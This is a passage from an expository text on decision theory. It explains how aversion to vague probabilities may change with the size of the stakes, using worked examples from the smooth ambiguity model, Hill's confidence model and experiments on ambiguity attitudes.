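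An example from the early version of Klibanoff and colleagues' paper shows decreasing absolute aversion. A bettor with a logarithmic φ chooses between a known 0.18 chance of winning 1 unit of money and a vague chance that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The bettor prefers the known chance, even though the vague one averages 0.2. If both bets also include a known 50% chance of winning 100 units on a separate event, the same bettor prefers the vague bet, because the extra 50 units of expected utility move the choice to a nearly straight part of the logarithmic curve.

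Raising the prize from 10 to 1,000 euros multiplies the utility of winning and leaves the utility of losing unchanged, so whether the bettor switches depends on relative aversion. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) defines decreasing relative aversion by comparing mixtures. Suppose a person prefers a vague bet to a constant one when each comes with probability α and the worst outcome comes otherwise. Under decreasing relative aversion, the person must still prefer the vague bet when α is larger.

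A bet for 10 euros is as good as some small chance of the same bet for 1,000. So a person with decreasing relative aversion to vagueness who chooses the vague bet over the precise one for 10 euros must also choose it for 1,000. Constant relative aversion requires the same choice at both prizes. If a person chooses the vague bet for 10 euros and the precise bet for 1,000, their relative aversion must increase somewhere between those prizes.

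In the smooth model, aversion to vagueness depends on the curvature of φ. Absolute aversion at a utility level y is −φ″(y)/φ′(y), and relative aversion is y times that. If relative aversion rises with y, the matching probability falls as the prize grows. The table applies five versions of φ to the running example, where the chance of winning is either 0.3 or 0.8 and utility equals the amount in euros.

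| φ(y) | Absolute aversion | Relative aversion | Matching probability, 10 euros | Matching probability, 1,000 euros | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √y | falls | constant, 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.520 | vague at both |
| ln y | falls | constant, 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | precise at both |
| −exp(−0.01y) | constant | rises | 0.547 | 0.369 | vague, then precise |
| ln(50 + y) | falls | rises | 0.544 | 0.495 | vague, then precise |
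| ln y + y/100 | falls | falls | 0.493 | 0.540 | precise, then vague |

Absolute aversion falls in four of the five rows, and every combination of choices appears among those four. We therefore cannot infer anything about the switch from evidence that people tolerate vagueness better when they are better off in absolute terms.

Rules that satisfy certainty independence, such as maxmin, have constant absolute and constant relative aversion to vagueness. Variational preferences have constant absolute aversion, and confidence preferences have constant relative aversion. Fabbri and colleagues developed general forms that allow either kind of aversion to rise or fall. They also studied markets in which the total amount of goods is certain. If absolute aversion decreases and relative aversion increases, as with ln(50 + y), then under some technical conditions people who share a belief have no reason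 to bet against each other. If relative aversion decreases, they may bet even though they agree.

### The bettor's other money

The function ln(50 + y) could describe someone whose φ is logarithmic but who counts 50 euros already in their pocket along with what the bet may bring. This person prefers the vague bet when

(50 + 0.3x)(50 + 0.8x) > (50 + 0.5x)²,

which reduces to 5x > 0.01x², or x < 500. A bettor who ignored the 50 euros would have constant relative aversion and take the precise bet at every prize. So a φ that never produces the switch when people consider each bet in isolation can produce it when they consider their total resources.

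The bettor switches bets when the prize is ten times the money in their pocket. With 500 euros instead of 50, they would take the vague bet for any prize below 5,000 euros. The bettor therefore tolerates vagueness more as they get richer and less as the stake grows.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Wealth Effects*, studied how attitudes to vagueness change when a person becomes wealthier but the bets stay the same. They found that these attitudes can be classified as increasing, constant or decreasing only if the person has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that extra wealth does not change how the person values bets with known odds. Otherwise, a change in attitude to risk would interfere with the comparison.

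People with constant absolute risk aversion have either linear or exponential utility. If utility is linear, extra wealth adds the same amount to every utility, so the effect of wealth depends on absolute ambiguity aversion. If it is exponential, extra wealth multiplies every utility by the same factor, so the effect depends on how preferences respond to multiplication. A risk-averse person with variational preferences can therefore have constant ambiguity aversion in utility but not in euros. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also considered proportional increases in wealth, which required assuming constant relative risk aversion. Under that assumption, a person whose attitude to vagueness stays constant as wealth increases proportionally invests the same share of their wealth in an uncertain asset whether rich or poor.

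### Scaling the chances and keeping the prize

Baillon and Placido tested both kinds of aversion with 78 people in Rotterdam. Every vague bet paid either 30 euros or nothing, and the experimenters varied only the chances of winning. Each urn contained ten yellow and green balls in unknown proportion, with at least one of each colour, plus known numbers of red, black or blue balls. The experimenters measured matching probabilities with lists of choices. The results exclude eight people who repeatedly chose plainly worse options.

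Under constant relative aversion, adding losing balls to an urn must lower the matching probability by the same proportion as it lowers the chances of winning. The table gives the difference between the matching probability in the larger urn and this prediction. In every larger urn, the best guess was a 25% chance of winning.

| Winning colours | Balls in smaller and larger urn | Chance in the larger urn | Yellow version | Green version |
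|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow or green alone | 10 and 20 | half | 3 points too low | 3 points too low |
| With red and black | 30 and 60 | half | 1 point too low | 1 point too low |
| With red and black | 20 and 60 | one third | 1 point too low | 2 points too low |

All six differences are statistically significant and point to decreasing relative aversion. In the ten-ball urn, people on average treated the vague bet as equivalent to a known 48% chance. In the 20-ball urn, they treated it as equivalent to a chance of about 21%, whereas constant relative aversion predicts 24%.

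If a half chance of the prize is equivalent to a prize with half the utility, the 21% corresponds to a matching probability of 42% for a bet on the ten-ball urn with the smaller prize. A person with these values, choosing between the vague odds and a known 45% chance of the same prize, would take the known odds for the smaller prize and the vague odds for the larger one. This is the reverse of the pattern in the running example.

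The tests of absolute aversion added red balls, or red and black balls, to the winning colours, which raised every possible chance of winning by 25 or 50 percentage points. Matching probabilities rose by two to four percentage points more than constant absolute aversion predicts. The participants therefore became more tolerant of vagueness as their chances improved, but this is compatible with increasing relative aversion, as with ln(50 + y).

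Baillon and Placido also classified participants individually, allowing an error of 5%. Of the 70 participants, 34 had decreasing relative aversion, 26 had constant relative aversion, and 10 had the increasing relative aversion that the switch requires. Among the 29 who were ambiguity averse overall, 15 had decreasing, 9 had constant and 5 had increasing relative aversion.

The step from chances to prizes assumes that people value a bet in proportion to its known chance of winning, as expected utility requires. The participants instead paid more than the average payoff for a known 25% chance of winning and less for a known 75% chance. Baillon and Placido calculated how much such distortions could bias each test. They left the most sensitive comparison, between the 10-ball and 20-ball urns, out of the classification. The most robust comparison, between the 30-ball and 60-ball urns, showed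 one of the smallest differences, at one percentage point. They acknowledged that such distortions could have produced the small average differences, so they put more weight on the individual classifications.

The step also assumes that people react to a small chance of a prize as they do to a small prize. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of insensitivity, someone's matching probability is 0.05 + 0.8p at every prize, where p is their best guess. It is then 0.45 for a best guess of 0.5 and 0.25 for a best guess of 0.25. Since 0.25 is more than half of 0.45, this test would classify the person as having increasing relative aversion, although the size of the prize never affects their choices. Baillon and Placido's participants deviated in the other direction, so this insensitivity cannot explain their results, but in a test of this type an effect of likelihood can look like an effect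 of stakes.

### Estimates from conflicting experts

In *Ellsberg re-revisited*, Berger and Bosetti (2016) varied the money as well as the chances. They recruited 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan and paid each of them up to 35 euros, plus a fee for taking part. For the vague bets, the students did not know the number or proportions of the balls in an urn. They knew only the estimates of two "experts", who sometimes disagreed completely.

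In one task, the students compared sure amounts with a bet that paid 25 euros or 4 euros. When the chance of 25 euros was a known 50%, they valued the bet at between 11.92 and 13.22 euros on average. When one expert was sure it would pay 25 euros and the other was sure it would pay 4, they valued it at between 10.25 and 11.80 euros on average. Of the 169 students who answered consistently, only two took the sure amount every time, as the strict maxmin rule predicts.

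Berger and Bosetti then estimated utility and φ together, using the students' choices in eight lists. Absolute aversion decreased with utility, and relative aversion was roughly constant, at about 0.53. When they let relative aversion vary, it fell slightly, but the fall was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.062). In the running example, a relative aversion of 0.53 gives a matching probability of about 0.52 at every prize, so the bettor always takes the vague bet. Because of their estimates, Berger and Bosetti advised against an exponential φ, the simplest form that yields the switch.

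Their estimates assume that the students had only the money from the experiment. If the students also considered their other money, the same choices would imply a different φ, and a larger stake could still affect them more than a smaller one. Baillon and Placido's test avoids this problem because it measures relative aversion starting from the outcome of losing the bet, however much money the person has.

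The sums also limit what either experiment can show. An exponential φ with a coefficient of 0.01 would lower the matching probability in the running example only from 0.547 at 10 euros to 0.539 at 35 euros, a change too small for choice lists to detect reliably. But a bettor with that φ would hardly mind vagueness for such sums, and participants in both experiments did mind it. A coefficient of about 0.03 would give the matching probability of 0.52 that Berger and Bosetti's estimates imply at 35 euros, and would produce the switch at about 56 euros. But it would also make people almost neutral at 5 euros, whereas the estimates imply about the same aversion over the whole range. A φ with constant relative aversion up to 35 euros and increasing relative aversion beyond that would fit Berger and Bosetti's data and still produce the switch for prizes in the hundreds of euros, which neither experiment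 offered.

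## Rules in which the stakes decide which probabilities count

In the smooth and variational models, a bettor considers the same probabilities whatever the size of the prize. A bettor could instead consider different probabilities at different stakes, relying on a rough estimate when little is at stake and allowing for worse possibilities when more is. This is close to the reasoning of Ellsberg's bettor, who agreed to bet pennies on his best guess.

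Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin developed the idea in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982). Their example is Miss Julie, who can bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in match A well and expects an even contest. She knows nothing about the players in match B. In match C, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other an amateur, so she expects a one-sided match, but she doesn't know which player is which. If pressed, she would give every player a 50% chance of winning. Gärdenfors and Sahlin think she could still reasonably bet on match A at even odds and refuse to bet on B or C.

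Her best guess is the same each time, but the sets of probabilities behind it are very different. For match A, she takes only values near 0.5 seriously. For match B, almost any value could be right. For match C, the true chance must be close to 0 or close to 1, so she can rule out her best guess as the true chance.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin give each probability assignment a number, its epistemic reliability, which measures how well the person's information supports it. The person discards every assignment with reliability below a cut-off, then applies the maxmin rule to the rest.

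Suppose Miss Julie can bet on a player in match B, winning 30 if the player wins and losing 20 otherwise. If the player's chance of winning is 0.5, the bet is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5. Suppose 0.5 has a reliability of 1, 0.25 and 0.75 have a reliability of 0.6, and she considers no other values. With a cut-off of 0.8, only 0.5 remains, and she accepts. With a cut-off of 0.5, all three values remain, and she judges the bet by the worst of them. At 0.25 the bet is worth −7.5, so she refuses. At this cut-off she would also refuse the same bet on the other player, which is worth −7.5 if the first player's chance is 0.75. A higher cut-off makes her bolder because it leaves fewer probabilities for her to consider.

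Gärdenfors and Sahlin tie the cut-off to a person's willingness to take risks, but they give no formula connecting it to the stake. If the cut-off stays the same when the stake changes, the choice also stays the same. A bet that wins 3,000 or loses 2,000 has an expected value of 500 if the chance of winning is 0.5 and −750 if it is 0.25. With the same cut-off, Miss Julie decides as she did before.

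### Requiring more confidence for larger sums

Three decades later, Hill made the connection to the stake explicit in a model based on the maxim that larger stakes call for more confidence in a belief, as in the factory example.

A confidence ranking replaces the reliability numbers with a nested family of sets of probabilities, in which a larger set represents only the judgements that the person makes with more confidence. In one of Hill's examples, data on a nuclear reactor put the chance that a certain part fails in extreme conditions between 0.0002 and 0.0005 at the 95% confidence level, and between 0.00005 and 0.00065 at the 99% level. Every value in both intervals is at most 0.00065, but only the narrower interval excludes values below 0.0002, so someone relying on these data should be more confident that the chance is at most 0.00065 than that it is at least 0.0002. Hill (2018) points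 out in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* that Gärdenfors and Sahlin's measure yields a confidence ranking if we keep the order of the probability assignments and drop the numbers.

The model also needs a function D, the cautiousness coefficient, which assigns one of the sets in the ranking to each decision. Higher stakes never get a smaller set. In the maxmin version of the model, a bet f is worth

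the minimum, over all P in D(f), of the expected utility of f under P.

The only difference from the ordinary maxmin rule is that D(f) replaces a fixed set.

To apply this to the running example, let utility equal the amount in euros and suppose that for a prize of x, up to 1,000 euros, the bettor considers every chance of winning the vague bet within

0.55 ± 0.25 × x/1,000.

The range is almost a single point for a prize of 10 euros and runs from 0.3 to 0.8 for a prize of 1,000.

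| Prize in euros | Range of chances | Vague bet, worst case | Precise bet | Choice under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5475 to 0.5525 | 5.48 | 5 | vague |
| 100 | 0.525 to 0.575 | 52.50 | 50 | vague |
| 200 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 100 | 100 | indifferent |
| 500 | 0.425 to 0.675 | 212.50 | 250 | precise |
| 1,000 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 300 | 500 | precise |

The bettor switches at 200 euros, where the lower probability drops to 0.5. The best guess stays at 0.55, and the bettor has learned nothing new about either urn.

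Like other rules that never favour vagueness, the maxmin version produces the switch only when the vague bet has the higher best-guess probability. The bettor must also be only mildly averse to vagueness at small sums. Hill's model does not require the range of probabilities to start from a single point or to widen evenly, so it can fit the many people who avoid vague odds for a $15 prize. But if the range already reaches below 0.5 at 10 euros, the bettor takes the precise bet at every prize and never switches.

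### Having no preference

Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, combines the same ranking with the unanimity rule. The set of probabilities now depends on which two options a person is comparing, and the person prefers one only if every probability in the set favours it. In the running example, the bettor prefers the vague bet for any prize below 200 euros, because every chance in the range is above 0.5. Above 200 euros, the range includes chances on both sides of 0.5, and the bettor prefers neither bet.

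Hill illustrates this with an urn containing unknown numbers of black and white balls. A woman has seen fifteen draws with replacement, nine of them black. She can take a small bet on black that is worth more than nothing on average if the chance of black is above 0.4. If the chance were exactly 0.4, nine or more black balls would come up about 9.5% of the time, so her evidence against 0.4 passes a statistical test at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. Hill finds it reasonable for her to accept this bet but have no preference when the sums at stake are 100,000 times larger, because more important decisions call for stricter tests.

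Someone might always prefer spending another $10 on a bet to keeping the money, whatever bets they already hold. Ordinary transitivity would then commit them to spending $10,000 on a thousand such bets. Hill requires a preference between the two ends of a chain only if the person would still hold every preference in it when the stakes are at least as high as in the final choice. The person can therefore be undecided about spending the $10,000, but cannot prefer to keep it.

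The unanimity version alone does not explain why anyone would take the precise bet for 1,000 euros, because it leaves them with no preference and they still have to choose. Hill describes two ways of choosing without a preference. An entrepreneur who goes on gut feeling uses every belief, however shaky. A bettor who does this in the running example relies on the best guess of 0.55 and takes the vague bet at every prize. A government that bases its climate policy only on scientific certainties uses just the beliefs that are firm enough for the decision. A bettor who does the same and judges each bet by its worst case takes the precise bet above 200 euros, as in the maxmin version. Whether a bettor switches depends on how they choose when they have no preference.

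### What counts as the stake

In the table above, the range depends on the prize, but Hill's 2013 paper defines the stake of a bet as its worst possible consequence. For a bet that wins x or nothing, the worst consequence is nothing, whether x is 10 euros or 1,000. The bettor therefore uses the same set of probabilities for both prizes, so the prize cancels and the switch disappears. To get the switch for gains, we have to measure the stake differently, such as by the largest sum that a person can win or lose, which Hill does in the appendix to the 2018 article.

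For losses, the two definitions agree. Suppose each bet now costs the bettor x euros if the draw is not a winning ball. The best guess for the probability of losing the vague bet is 0.45. If the bettor considers the range 0.45 ± 0.25 × x/1,000, the worst case is its upper end. For a possible loss of 10 euros, the vague bet is worth −4.53 euros at worst and the precise bet −5 euros, so the bettor takes the vague bet. For a possible loss of 1,000 euros, the values are −700 and −500 euros, so the bettor takes the precise bet. The bettor again switches at 200 euros.

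Measuring the stake by the largest sum can lead a bettor to prefer a ticket that never pays more than another and sometimes pays less. Suppose a bettor relies on a range of 0.5 to 0.6 for a prize of 500 euros but needs much more confidence for 550 euros and so uses the full range of 0.3 to 0.8. In the maxmin version, a ticket that pays 500 euros on the vague urn is worth 250 euros, and a ticket that pays 550 euros on the same draw is worth 165, so the bettor would prefer the 500-euro ticket. This does not happen with the even widening in the table, because the value of the vague bet keeps rising with the prize up to 1,000 euros.

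The problem cannot arise if a bet's stake is defined as its worst consequence. When one bet pays at least as much as another whatever happens, its worst consequence is at least as good, so the bettor evaluates it with the same set of probabilities or a smaller one. The unanimity version also avoids the problem, because the bettor compares both tickets using one set, and the 550-euro ticket is better under every probability in that set.

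Hill treats each definition of "the stakes" as a separate model with its own implications for behaviour. This is his answer to the possible objection that the term is too loosely defined to explain anything, since we could pick whichever definition fits a given choice. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* leaves the definition open and requires only some general properties. For example, it must be possible to rank any two choices by their stakes, and a small change in the options must not make the stakes jump. *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (Hill 2018) derives the stakes from people's choices, including choices to leave a decision to someone else or to a later time, instead of assuming them in advance.

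The definition may also depend on how a person sees a bet. Someone who already counts on winning the 1,000 euros could regard getting nothing as a loss of 1,000, like a manager whose investment misses its target. The worst consequence then gets worse as the prize grows, and the switch appears for gains as well.

### Beliefs and tastes

One of Hill's main arguments for the model is that it separates what people believe from what they want, whereas the ordinary maxmin rule uses a single set of probabilities that reflects both.

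In Hill's model, the confidence ranking represents a person's beliefs, and the cautiousness coefficient represents their taste for acting on beliefs they hold with limited confidence. Hill imagines Ann and Bob, who have the same ranking and are considering a bet of $1 billion on black from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. Ann allows for any chance of black from 0 to 1, while Bob allows only for chances from 0.25 to 0.75. Ann believes as firmly as Bob that the chance lies between 0.25 and 0.75, but she needs more confidence than he does to stake $1 billion on it. In the running example, a less cautious person with the same beliefs as our bettor might use the same range only when the prize is ten times as large, and so would switch at 2,000 euros instead of 200.

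This separation is useful when some people supply the facts and others make the decision. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill 2025) applies it to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists attach levels of confidence to statements about probability. Policymakers then choose how much confidence to require. The IPCC says with high confidence that equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is likely to lie between 2.5 and 4°C. It says with only medium confidence that the figure is very likely below 5°C. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Policymakers who accept medium confidence can put the chance of more than 5°C at no more than 10%. If they think the decision requires high confidence, they set aside the statement about 5°C, and the remaining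 statement allows a chance of up to 34%.

The smooth model offers the same separation but needs numerical weights on the probabilities. Hill's ranking needs only an order, so an expert has to say which of two judgements deserves more confidence, but not how much more. Hill (2022) uses confidence rankings to describe how people revise their beliefs when evidence contradicts them.

In Robert Nau's 1992 theory of confidence-weighted probabilities, each statement about a probability carries a number for the confidence behind it. Suppose we read this number as the largest sum in euros that a person would bet on the statement. Our bettor would then give a weight of 40 to the statement that the chance of winning the vague bet is at least 0.54, a weight of 200 to at least 0.5, and a weight of 1,000 to at least 0.3. Hill describes Nau's model as roughly a special case of the unanimity version in reduced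 form, because it does not distinguish the confidence ranking from the cautiousness coefficient, so a weight of 200 could belong to a cautious person with good information or a bold person with poor information.

### Weights that depend on what the bet is worth

Ozbek's theory uses the bet's certainty equivalent as the stake, so it needs no separate definition of the stake. Because a bet's value then appears on both sides of the equation that determines it, the weights must change gradually enough for the equation to have exactly one solution for every bet. The theory also assumes that paying more never makes a bet less attractive, which rules out the preference for the 500-euro ticket.

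If the person dislikes vagueness at every level, the event weights at each level are equivalent to a set of probabilities, and the person judges each bet by its worst case over the set for that bet's level. As the level rises, the set may grow, as it does in Hill's model, but it may also shrink or shift, so the sets need not be nested as Hill's are.

An experimenter can measure these weights with fairly small bets around a sure amount. Suppose a person is indifferent between v for sure and a bet that pays v + a if an event happens and v − b if it does not. The weight of the event at level v is then b/(a + b), with all amounts measured in utility. In the earlier example, the weight of winning from the vague urn was 0.55 minus 1/5,000 of the certainty equivalent, so it is 0.53 at a level of 100 euros and 0.46 at 450. For a chance to gain 10 euros, the person would accept a possible loss of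 up to 11.28 euros at the 100-euro level but only up to 8.52 euros at the 450-euro level.

The same weights have a surprising implication for losses, where the certainty equivalent is negative. Suppose the vague bet loses x if no winning ball comes up. Its certainty equivalent c then has to solve

c = −x × (0.45 + c/5,000).

For a possible loss of 1,000 euros, the vague bet's value c is −375, much better than the precise bet's −500. The weight on losing falls from almost 0.45 for a loss of 10 euros to 0.375 for a loss of 1,000. A person who takes the precise bet for a large gain therefore takes the vague bet for a large loss, whereas Hill's maxmin bettor takes the precise bet in both cases. Ozbek's theory permits other schedules of weights, so experiments on losses would test only this schedule, not the whole theory.

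### Telling the rules apart

Under the maxmin version of Hill's model, the matching probability for a gain is the lower probability in the set the person uses for that prize. An experimenter can therefore see the range widen by raising the prize. Hill proves that a full set of preferences uniquely determines both the confidence ranking and the cautiousness coefficient, but an experiment with prizes up to 35 euros can only reveal the sets people use at those stakes.

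Separating beliefs from tastes takes at least two vague urns. Suppose our bettor knows more about a second urn, for which the range is 0.55 ± 0.125 × x/1,000. The bettor switches at 400 euros for this urn, instead of 200 for the original. Someone with the same beliefs who becomes equally cautious at half the prize switches at 100 euros for the original urn and 200 for the second. Someone with the bettor's caution who knows as much about the original urn as about the second switches at 400 for both. More caution therefore lowers both switching points, while better information about one urn raises only that urn's.

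Adding a sure sum to both outcomes also helps distinguish the models. The table shows what would happen to a bettor's dislike of vagueness in three experiments, each starting with a bet of 100 euros or nothing. The Ozbek row uses the schedule of weights from the example above.

| Rule | Win 1,000 instead of 100 | Lose 1,000 instead of 100 | Add 500 euros to both outcomes of the bet to win 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
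| Hill, stake is the worst consequence | no change | stronger | weaker |
| Hill, stake is the largest sum | stronger | stronger | stronger |
| Ozbek, example weights | stronger | weaker | stronger |
| Smooth model, exponential φ | stronger | stronger | no change |

The last column holds only if people think of the 500 euros as part of the bet. If they set it aside, nothing should change under any of the rules.

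Hill cites Baillon and Placido's experiment as evidence that attitudes to vagueness vary, and suggests that the confidence maxim could justify this variation. The participants tolerated vagueness better when extra winning balls raised every possible chance of winning. We should expect this if the stake is the worst consequence, because the worst case had improved. If the stake is the best or largest outcome, measured in utility, they should have become more cautious. They also became slightly more averse to vagueness when extra losing balls scaled the chances down, whereas the worst-consequence definition implies no change and the largest-sum definition implies less aversion. The definition that gives the switch for gains therefore fits these data worse. But these small average effects are weak evidence, and participants may have thought that the same 30 euros was at stake every time, in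 which case the experiment does not test the maxim.

Bouchouicha and colleagues' experiment in Addis Ababa varied the sums at stake. The maxmin version predicts that larger sums increase aversion at every probability, so, like the smooth model with an exponential φ, it fits only the clearer half of their results. Hill's 2025 work also includes a version that applies the Hurwicz rule to a set of probabilities that grows with the stake. Suppose the weight on the worst case is 0.7. If the range around a best guess of 0.1 grows from a single point to 0 to 0.5, a bet to win is valued as if its probability had risen from 0.1 to 0.15. If the range around 0.9 grows from a single point to 0.5 to 1, the bet is valued as if its probability had fallen from 0.9 to 0.65.

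| Outcome | Event weight, small sum | Event weight, large sum | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely gain | 0.10 | 0.15 | slightly more seeking |
| Likely gain | 0.90 | 0.65 | much more averse |
| Unlikely loss | 0.10 | 0.35 | much more averse |
| Likely loss | 0.90 | 0.85 | slightly more seeking |

All four directions match the Ethiopian results. The difference in strength matches too, since only the two increases in aversion were clearly significant in those results. The match depends on ranges that widen mainly towards the middle of the scale. If the range at even odds grows to 0.25 to 0.75, the weight of a gain would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, but Bouchouicha and colleagues detected no change. The model may be wrong at even odds, or the experiment may have been too small to find a moderate effect.

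A computer simulation gives some evidence about how well such a rule performs, though not about whether people follow it. *Evidential Reasoning in a Network Usage Prediction Testbed* (2013) credits Ronald Loui with proposing in 1985 that the width of probability intervals should vary with the stakes. Its programs bet on computer network use, using intervals estimated from samples. A program that varied its confidence level between 0.7 and 0.9 had a ratio of gains to losses of 5.3, compared with 4.0 at a fixed level of 0.7 and 4.8 at a fixed level of 0.9. But it used a lower confidence level, and so a narrower interval, for larger bets, which is the opposite of Hill's maxim. The comparison covered only 40 queries, too few to show that using narrower intervals for larger bets gives better results.

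## Explanations that need no dislike of vagueness

The smooth, variational and confidence models all explain the switch by a dislike of vagueness that grows with the stake. But someone who assigns a single probability to each event and maximises expected utility can also take the vague bet for 10 euros and the precise one for 1,000, if the two situations differ in more than the size of the prize. The person offering the larger bet may know more about the urn. The bettor may take the smaller bet to learn about the urn, may have several bets on it, or may have to explain a loss to someone else.

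### Opponents who know more

Someone who offers a bet on the vague urn may have looked inside it. Suppose the urn is equally likely to hold 30 or 80 winning balls, and an opponent who has looked offers the bet only when it holds 30. An offer from an opponent who has not looked leaves the chance of winning at 0.55. If q is the probability that an offer comes from someone who has looked, the chance of winning is

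0.55 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.55 − 0.25q,

which is below 0.5 when q is above 0.2. An opponent who has looked makes the offer only half the time, so q reaches 0.2 when one possible opponent in three has looked.

A large prize makes an informed opponent more likely. If looking into the urn takes 20 euros' worth of trouble, nobody would do it to avoid paying out 10 euros, but many people would to avoid paying out 1,000. Suppose a bettor puts q, the probability that the opponent is informed, at 0.05 for the small prize and 0.4 for the large one. The chance of winning the vague bet is then 0.5375 for the small prize and 0.45 for the large one, so the bettor switches to the precise bet when the prize is large. Miss Julie, who knows nothing about the players in match B, would have similar reason to suspect a stranger who offers her a bet on it.

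*Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris, 1997) works out how strong this caution is when both sides have private information. Two people start with different probabilities that a Republican will win a presidential election. Each receives a private signal, a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher if the Republican will win. A bet at given odds goes ahead only if both accept, so each must consider what the other's acceptance reveals.

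In one example, a person who starts with a probability of 3/4 that the Republican will win can bet on it at even odds against someone who starts with 1/4. If the first person ignored the opponent's information, they would accept the bet with a signal as low as 0.25. If both people consider each other's information, the first needs a signal of at least 0.5, because the opponent's willingness to bet is evidence against a Republican win. The two would never bet if the first person's initial odds were no more than four times the opponent's.

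Morris shows that when the signals vary smoothly enough, each person has a range of odds at which they refuse to bet on either side. This looks just like ambiguity aversion. The range tends to widen when either bettor has better information. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, studied the same problem for a dealer who trades with people who may be better informed. Even with no trading costs and no aversion to risk, such a dealer has to sell at a higher price than he buys at.

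The bets in Morris's theory do not vary in size, but Morris quotes the mathematician Émile Borel on how a bet's size can change the judgement that players are betting on. In poker, a large bet tends to convince the other players that the bettor has a good hand.

An experimenter can remove this motive by letting subjects choose the winning colour, because an offer to bet on either colour reveals nothing about the urn. Morris accepts that his theory therefore cannot directly explain Ellsberg's two-urn problem. He suggests that subjects in that problem follow a habit that serves them well elsewhere, where someone who invites bets on both sides is probably about to exploit them.

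If that habit is the cause, people should mind vagueness less when nobody knows the odds. Oechssler and Roomets (2015), in *A test of mechanical ambiguity*, used a device whose odds neither they nor their subjects knew. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, describes how balls bounced down a slope through nails that volunteers had hammered in without knowing why. Most subjects were still ambiguity averse, about the same share as when someone could have known the odds.

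Chen himself found the opposite. Participants in Zurich filled one another's virtual urns by choosing between two symbols, such as a heart and a smiley face, and could then bet on a symbol or on a fair coin. In 14 of 16 sessions, with 418 participants in all, the symbols were more popular than the coin. The preference persisted in another experiment that paid 4 euros for a correct bet. But participants mostly bet on the symbol they had sent to others, and may have thought they could guess what other people would choose. If so, they put their chance of winning above one half, and someone mildly averse to vagueness could have made the same choices.

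These experiments did not vary the prize, but Kovářík and colleagues did. Their students chose the winning colour, so suspicion is a less plausible explanation for the one comparison where a larger prize favoured the precise urn. If suspicion grew with the stakes, it should also make every vague bet less attractive, but doubling the sums in Addis Ababa had no clear effect on the value of vague bets on unlikely gains.

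### Small bets that teach

A bettor may try a vague bet to learn about the urn, much as a farmer may sow an untested seed in one corner of a field before planting the rest with it. Suppose the precise urn now has 60 winning balls in 100, while the vague one still has 30 or 80 with equal probability. For a single draw, the vague bet is worse, with a 0.55 chance of winning against 0.6 for the precise bet. But the bettor will make two bets and will see the result of the first before making the second. If the first bet is on the vague urn, the ball goes back before the next draw.

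| Result of trying the vague urn | Probability | Chance that the vague urn wins next time | Better second bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.55 | 0.664 | vague |
| Loss | 0.45 | 0.411 | precise, at 0.6 |

A win makes it more likely that the urn holds 80 winning balls, and a loss makes it more likely that it holds 30. Choosing the better bet in each case raises the probability of winning the second round from 0.6 to 0.55 × 0.664 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.635. The trial therefore lowers expected winnings by 0.05 of the first prize and raises them by 0.035 of the second. The net effect is a gain when the second prize is more than about 1.43 times the first.

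With a prize of 10 euros followed by one of 1,000, a trial on the vague urn lowers the expected winnings from the first bet by 50 cents and raises those from the second by 35 euros. The trial fails 45% of the time, and the bettor then chooses the precise urn for the larger prize. An observer would then see a vague bet for 10 euros and a precise bet for 1,000. If the prize is the same in every round, the trial is worthwhile only when at least two more rounds follow. Three rounds that start with the vague urn bring 1.836 wins on average, compared with 1.8 for three rounds on the precise urn.

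Unlike a growing dislike of vagueness, learning can thus produce the switch even when the vague bet has the lower estimated chance of winning. When the two estimates are equal, trying the vague bet first does not reduce the chance of winning the first round. If the precise urn has 50 winning balls and the vague one has 25 or 75, the trial raises the chance of winning the second round from 0.5 to 0.5625.

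The order of the bets matters, however. If the 1,000-euro bet comes first, trying the vague urn costs 50 euros on that bet and gains 35 cents on the next, so the bettor takes the precise bet. The bettor has then learned nothing about the vague urn, and takes the precise bet for 10 euros as well. An experimenter can therefore test for learning by reversing the order, or prevent it by revealing no results until all the choices are made.

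In the main experiments on stakes, by Bouchouicha and colleagues and by Kovářík and colleagues, students made all their choices before the experimenters played any bet, so learning from earlier outcomes cannot explain the results, though it may explain many similar choices outside the laboratory. Bricet (2018), in *The price for instrumentally valuable information*, designed an experiment in which subjects can watch draws from an unknown urn, to measure how much people value this kind of learning.

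### Several bets on one urn

Two bets on the same unknown urn tend to win or lose together. Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, compare this to buying a used car. If the car is in poor condition, several parts are likely to fail, so the repair bills tend to be all high or all low.

They apply this to Ellsberg's two urns. The bettor picks one urn and one colour for two draws, returning the ball after the first, and wins $100 each time that colour comes up. The table compares the 50–50 urn with an unknown urn in which every mixture is equally likely, and with an urn that is equally likely to be all red or all black. The last column gives the sure amount that a bettor with square-root utility finds as good as the two draws.

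| Urn | Win nothing | Win $100 | Win $200 | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | $73 |
| Unknown, all mixtures equally likely | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $65 |
| All one colour | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | $50 |

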